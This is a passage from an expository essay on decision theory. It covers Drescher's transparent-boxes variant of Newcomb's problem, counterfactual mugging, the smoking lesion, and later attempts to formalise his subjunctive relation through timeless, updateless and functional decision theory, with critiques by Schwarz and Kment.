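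He admits that this is too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk, but points out that people who agree with him do better. This should embarrass evidentialists who make the same point to causalists about the original problem. They can reply that among people who see the million, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. The answer then depends on whether to compare everyone who faces the predictor or only those who have seen a full box, and an agent in front of a full box knows she is in the second group.

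In a footnote in the book, Drescher considers another argument for taking one box. The argument is that the agent, for all she knows, is the simulated agent, and her choice will cause the real box to be full or empty. Drescher observes that if the real agent assumes she is real, her assumption is true, so it can't lead to a false conclusion about which choice is more lucrative. If taking one box is the better choice, it must therefore be better even for an agent who correctly assumes she is real. Her uncertainty about whether she is real can't be the whole justification.

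Self-knowledge doesn't help EDT here. In the smoking case, it removed evidence that should not have counted. But once the agent sees that the box is full, her act gives her no evidence about the million, and learning more about herself can't restore the connection that Drescher thinks she should act on.

The same thing can happen with ordinary causation. Stern describes a smoker who learns from an oracle that smoking causes cancer, but only by blackening the lungs, and that her lungs will in fact blacken. Once she knows this, smoking makes no further difference to her probability of cancer, so EDT recommends that she smoke, since she enjoys it. Lewis's version of CDT also implies that she should smoke, because the outcome is settled either way. On Sobel's version, she has reason to abstain, because her chance of cancer would be greater if she smoked. Sobel's answer resembles Drescher's in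 evaluating an act by what would be the case, even when the agent already knows what is the case. The transparent-boxes verdict is therefore less unusual than it first appears, though Sobel requires a causal connection and Drescher does not.

Drescher wants the verdict partly because of what it implies for ethics. In *Transcript*, two players in a prisoner's dilemma get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other player gets nothing. Drescher extends the argument for cooperating to cases where one person has already helped us and we must decide whether to help another. We know we have received the benefit, just as the agent knows the million is there, but he thinks we can still help for the sake of that benefit. He leaves open how far this holds among people who are not perfectly rational.

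### The dual-simulation variant

In another variant in the book, the predictor runs two simulations and a random event also plays a part. The large box is empty, and the agent can work out how the random event turned out. Drescher argues that she should still give up the $1,000 for the sake of a larger reward that she would have received if the event had gone the other way, provided she was someone who would give up the smaller sum.

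He defends this by assessing the choice with the probabilities that held before the random event, rather than with what she has since learned. In a simplified version with a fair coin, giving up $1,000 if the coin lands one way secures $1,000,000 if it lands the other way, for an average gain of $499,500. EDT uses what she knows now, and given that knowledge, giving up the money gains her nothing. Drescher thinks his conclusion is easier to justify if the event is quantum and every outcome occurs in some branch of the universe, because the original probabilities then describe something physically real. He has since called his argument ad hoc and credited Vladimir Nesov with a cleaner case, counterfactual mugging, which needs only one simulation and in which the agent is told how the coin landed.

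Drescher recommends using the original probabilities in general, even in mundane decisions. This does not bring back the trouble with smoking. Smoking was a sign of the gene before the smoker noticed her craving, but on this approach she evaluates a rule for responding to what she may notice. In the earlier example, the gene affects whether she has a craving but not which rule she adopts, so her chance of cancer is 50% under either rule. Smoking whenever she has a craving is worth −49.5, since half the population has one, and never smoking is worth −50. She should smoke when she wants to, unless the gene also influences how people choose their rules.

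## Since 2009: attempts to define the missing relation

Readers of *Good and Real* soon asked what the subjunctive relation was. In April 2009 a reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor agreed with Drescher's conclusions about Newcomb's problem but not with his reasoning. The reviewer thought the relation behaved a lot like causation, and saw no reason to treat it as more than a correlation unless it was causation. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (UDT), had the same trouble understanding the relation, and found almost no citations of the book by evidentialists or causalists.

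The reviewer's own solution is that taking one box causes the million to be there. On this view, a person makes a choice some time before she notices that it is irrevocable, so the choice can come before the prediction and cause it. That may work if she has made up her mind when the predictor takes its snapshot, but it can't work for the raised hand, because nobody had decided a billion years ago whether Drescher would raise his hand.

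An analogy in *Transcript* suggests a relation intermediate between causation and mere correlation. If Drescher wants to predict what someone will get when adding two numbers, he can add them himself. Neither person's addition causes the other's, but both are doing the same calculation, so they will get the same answer if both add correctly. The later theories try to make this idea precise.

Drescher said in 2009 that work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others might be converging on a more rigorous theory than his own. Wei Dai later reported that Drescher had come to think that both the book's "modified evidentialist" approach and a newer one he called meta-circular were inadequate, and was starting over. Drescher apparently thought UDT was more promising, but not necessarily right either.

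### Acts a maximiser would not choose

The meta-circular approach replaces conditional probability with inference. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky describes an agent that knows some facts about the world and itself, draws inferences from them, and chooses the act that implies the set of facts it most prefers. Drescher saw that such an agent could run into a contradiction even in a trivial problem.

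Let the available acts be A1, A2 and so on up to A7, and let each act Ai be worth i. The agent works out that A7 is worth 7. It then considers A6 and reasons:

- Suppose I choose A6.
- I always choose an act that is worth at least as much as any other.
- A7 is worth 7.
- So A6 is worth at least 7.

But A6 is worth 6. Each step is sound, and the trouble comes from supposing an act that the agent's self-knowledge rules out.

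Yudkowsky points out that the inference would be sound if the agent had forgotten the problem and then learned from a trustworthy source that it had chosen A6. It should then conclude that A6 had looked best. But while it is still deciding, it should ask what would happen if it chose A6, and not treat the choice as evidence. Yudkowsky proposes to do this with Judea Pearl's causal diagrams. The agent sets its choice to A6, disregards whatever would normally lead to that choice, and recalculates only what depends on it. The value of A6 doesn't depend on whether the agent chooses it, so it stays at 6.

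Wei Dai thought a simpler procedure would do. The UDT agent models the world as a program that calls the agent's own decision procedure. To evaluate A6, the agent replaces that call with "return A6", runs the program and sees what utility results. The utility is 6, and there is no step at which the agent could infer anything else. Wei Dai even lets the agent assume, while predicting what will happen, that A6 is the best act, since a similar agent facing the same decision would then also choose A6. The agent drops the assumption before it calculates the utility.

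This settles the toy problem, but Yudkowsky replied that an agent seldom has the whole outside world as a program. The agent has to know that its choice is connected with the million in the box and not with whether the road is clear. In UDT, a component that Wei Dai called "mathematical intuition" supplies that knowledge. Yudkowsky proposed splitting this component into a part that builds a causal diagram and a part that updates it, and admitted that the first part was "still magic". Drescher's relation also leaves unexplained how the agent knows what its choice is connected with.

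Conditional probability can also lead an agent with coherent beliefs to choose badly. Suppose act A pays 10 unless some event G occurs, in which case it pays nothing. Act B pays 5. The probability of G is 0.1, and the choice does not affect it, so A is worth 9 by causal reasoning. But the agent may think G is more than 50% likely conditional on doing A, and then EDT recommends B.

For example, suppose the agent is 90% sure that it will choose B, and that its probability for G is 0.6 given A and about 0.044 given B. Its overall probability for G is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.044, or about 0.1, as required. A is worth 10 × 0.4 = 4, so the agent chooses B, just as it expected. The less likely it thinks A is, the less the laws of probability constrain its probabilities conditional on A. Experience won't correct the mistake, because an agent that never chooses A never finds out how often G occurs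 when it does. An evidentialist can reasonably object that the 0.6 must be wrong, since nothing in the example supports it. But the formula for EDT doesn't specify which conditional probabilities are reasonable, and it seems hard to explain what is wrong with this one without saying that G would be just as unlikely if the agent did A.

### Timeless decision theory

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky keeps Pearl's diagrams but changes what the agent supposes. Timeless decision theory (TDT) treats a choice as the output of an abstract computation, which may also run elsewhere. The diagram has a node for this output, with arrows to everything that runs the computation. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow goes to the agent's act and another to the predictor's simulation of her. When she supposes the output is "one box", both change, and so does the content of the box. TDT therefore recommends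 taking one box.

Yudkowsky's version of the smoking lesion, called Solomon's Problem, concerns chewing gum and fatal throat abscesses. People with a gene called CGTA are more likely to chew gum and much more likely to die of an abscess, but the gum itself gives some protection:

| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

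Chewing gum lowers the risk whether or not a person has the gene. But if 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene, about 81% of chewers die of an abscess, compared with about 20% of non-chewers. An evidentialist who knows only these statistics would give up gum, even though chewing it lowers her risk.

TDT recommends chewing. The gene comes before the agent's decision and doesn't carry out her computation, so there is no arrow from the computation's output to the gene. Supposing that she decides to chew therefore doesn't change her probability of having the gene, and chewing improves her chances whether she has it or not. TDT gives both of Drescher's verdicts for much the same reason as the test in the previous section, which is that if her reasoning came out differently, the prediction would differ but the gene would not.

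However, the theory relies on someone having drawn the diagram correctly. It is clear enough that an exact simulation carries out the agent's computation and that a gene doesn't, but the theory still needs a rule for a rough simulation, or for another person who reasons in a broadly similar way.

### A digit of pi

Drescher objected that TDT's graphs could also contain arrows where there should be none. He had asked Yudkowsky when one computation depends on another. Yudkowsky answered that it does if supposing an output for the second lets us infer something new about the output of the first. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, which Drescher posted in February 2010, describes a case in which this criterion seems to fail.

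The case is a variant of the transparent-boxes problem in which the simulation is infallible. The predictor also picks a very distant digit of pi and computes whether it is zero. The agent knows which digit it is but can't compute it, so for her the probability of a zero is 0.1. The predictor puts the million in the large box if either the simulated agent takes one box or the digit is zero, but not both.

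One-boxers here are people who take only the large box when they see the million, and two-boxers are people who take both. Anyone who finds the large box empty takes the $1,000.

| | Digit is not zero (90%) | Digit is zero (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

One-boxers average 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $900,100. Two-boxers average 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = $101,000.

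Now the agent sees the million. If she takes one box, she can infer that the digit isn't zero, because otherwise the box would have been empty. If she takes both, she can infer that it is zero. The digit therefore depends on her choice by Yudkowsky's criterion. If she also had a bet paying $10,000,000 on the digit being zero, TDT would tell her to take both boxes to win it. Drescher thinks this is plainly wrong because nobody has a choice about a digit of pi.

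Her best choice depends on which fact she holds fixed. If she holds fixed the million in front of her, the digit varies with her choice, and taking both boxes is worth $11,001,000, compared with $1,000,000 for taking one. If she holds the digit fixed, the million varies with her choice, and the bet adds the same amount to both options. Taking one box is then better by about $800,000, unless she has learned something about the digit from seeing the million.

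One commenter saw nothing wrong with taking both boxes, because if the predictor is infallible and a two-boxer sees the million, then her digit is zero, however unlikely that was. Drescher replied by imagining many trials with different people and different digits. The digit is zero in a tenth of the trials for two-boxers and one-boxers alike, so being a two-boxer doesn't help anyone win the bet. The commenter is right that every two-boxer who sees the million wins, but this is only because two-boxers whose digit isn't zero never see it.

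Drescher's informal relation seems to handle this case better than TDT does. In the raised-hand example he keeps the laws of nature fixed and lets the past vary. Presumably he would also keep mathematics fixed, so the digit would stay the same while the million varied. TDT can't keep all of mathematics fixed, because the output of the agent's computation is itself a mathematical fact, and under TDT she supposes that this output is different. TDT therefore needs a rule for which other mathematical facts would also be different. Drescher feared that needing such a rule made the theory circular, because a theory of the relation is itself supposed to specify what would be the case if she chose differently.

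Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished and hoped that some neat set of rules would cover such cases. A passage about reasoning with limited computing power, in the discussion of *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, gives a reason to think that such rules exist. Mathematicians believed that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved the conjecture. They considered this a substantial discovery, unlike the remark that the theorem follows from 2 = 1. They evidently had some way of telling relevant implications from trivial ones, although nobody had written it down as a method for making decisions.

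### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT) as a successor to TDT. An FDT agent asks what would happen if FDT recommended a certain act in her situation, rather than what would happen if she did it. Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). The most serious one for anyone hoping to define Drescher's relation is that their paper doesn't explain how to suppose that FDT recommends a given act, which it names as the main open question.

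FDT's recommendation in a given problem is a mathematical fact, so if FDT in fact recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two is supposing something impossible. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction and accept whatever follows. But everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent who did the same would conclude both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. She could refuse to draw some of these inferences, but then her probabilities would violate the ordinary laws, because she would be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while accepting something they rule out. It is also unclear whether, when she supposes that FDT gives a different answer in this problem, she should suppose that it gives different answers in other problems.

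Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. That could have been true or false, so the supposition isn't impossible. Drescher's own argument has the same advantage, because the agent's state at the time of the snapshot could have been one that leads to either choice. But Schwarz's suggestion still leaves open what else to hold fixed, which was the whole difficulty in the case with the digit of pi.

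He also thinks that FDT makes absurd recommendations. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make his life miserable, but he would much rather have a miserable life than none. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. He then ruins his life to secure an existence he already has. Drescher's agent likewise gives up $1,000 to secure a million she can already see, and anyone who finds the first case absurd has a reason to doubt that she should.

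Schwarz also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares use the medical cases against EDT without answering Ahmed and Price's argument that such cases would have to be highly unusual.

### When to follow which theory

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, starts from the facts that the agent's decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws of nature. She should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all of these facts. It follows that she should use EDT if she is certain that they determine what she will do, and CDT if she is certain that they don't. If she is unsure, the value of an act A is a weighted average:

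U(A) = p × V(A, if determined) + (1 − p) × U(A, if not determined)

Here V is the EDT value, and the U on the right is the CDT value. The weight p is her probability that the unaffected facts determine her choice, given that A is compatible with them.

In an example with a 99% accurate predictor, the agent starts out thinking that the million is as likely to be there as not. If she is certain that her choice is determined, one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000. If she is certain that it isn't, one box is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000. She might instead be 50% confident that her choice is determined and think that, if it is, either choice is equally likely. Half of the determined possibilities are incompatible with taking one box, so p is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. One box is then worth about $663,000 and both about $338,000. With these figures, she should take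 one box if she is more than about 0.2% confident that her choice is determined.

Kment's rule therefore supports one-boxing in the deterministic world that Drescher describes, but it gives what he would consider the wrong result for the smoking lesion. In a deterministic world the rule is the same as EDT. Under it, an agent who knows only the population statistics should abstain, since smoking is worth −73 and abstaining −26. With the same assumptions as before, she should abstain if she is more than about 4% confident that her choice is determined. Self-knowledge may lead her to the right choice, as it may for any follower of EDT, but the rule itself doesn't distinguish the gene from the predictor.

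It also conflicts with Drescher's remark that the world need only be "deterministic enough". Suppose the unaffected facts make one of the two choices 99.99% likely without quite determining it. Kment's rule then recommends taking both boxes. If the facts fully determine the choice, the value of taking one box jumps from $500,000 to $990,000. Kment accepts this jump because one of the acts becomes incompatible with the unaffected facts, and the agent's probability for the million given that an act is possible changes just as abruptly. But anyone who finds it reasonable to act on a very reliable prediction will find it strange that the last 0.01% matters so much.

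Another of Kment's examples is a problem for the idea of keeping the laws fixed and letting the past vary. In this version of Ahmed's bet, the agent bets on whether the laws and the actual state of the world yesterday together determine that she will not raise her hand. The payoffs are as before. She is certain of determinism, so she knows that she will lose a dollar if she raises her hand and win a dollar if she doesn't. But if she keeps the laws fixed and asks what would have happened if she had acted differently, she has to imagine a slightly different yesterday. The bet is about the actual yesterday, so its outcome would be the same. Raising her hand pays more on either outcome, so under this version of CDT she should raise it. Drescher would presumably want her to keep it down, in which case fixing the laws isn't enough to define his relation.

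It may also be possible to keep some of his recommendations without the relation. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* treats such verdicts as something like cooperation with one's past self rather than as part of a theory of rational choice. The agent who sees the million leaves the $1,000 because, before the prediction, she would have wanted to be someone who would leave it. This makes the advice easier to accept, and it doesn't tell anyone to give up smoking, because no earlier commitment would have changed a smoker's genes. But it doesn't cover the example Drescher began with, because nobody existed a billion years ago who could have wanted him to raise his hand.
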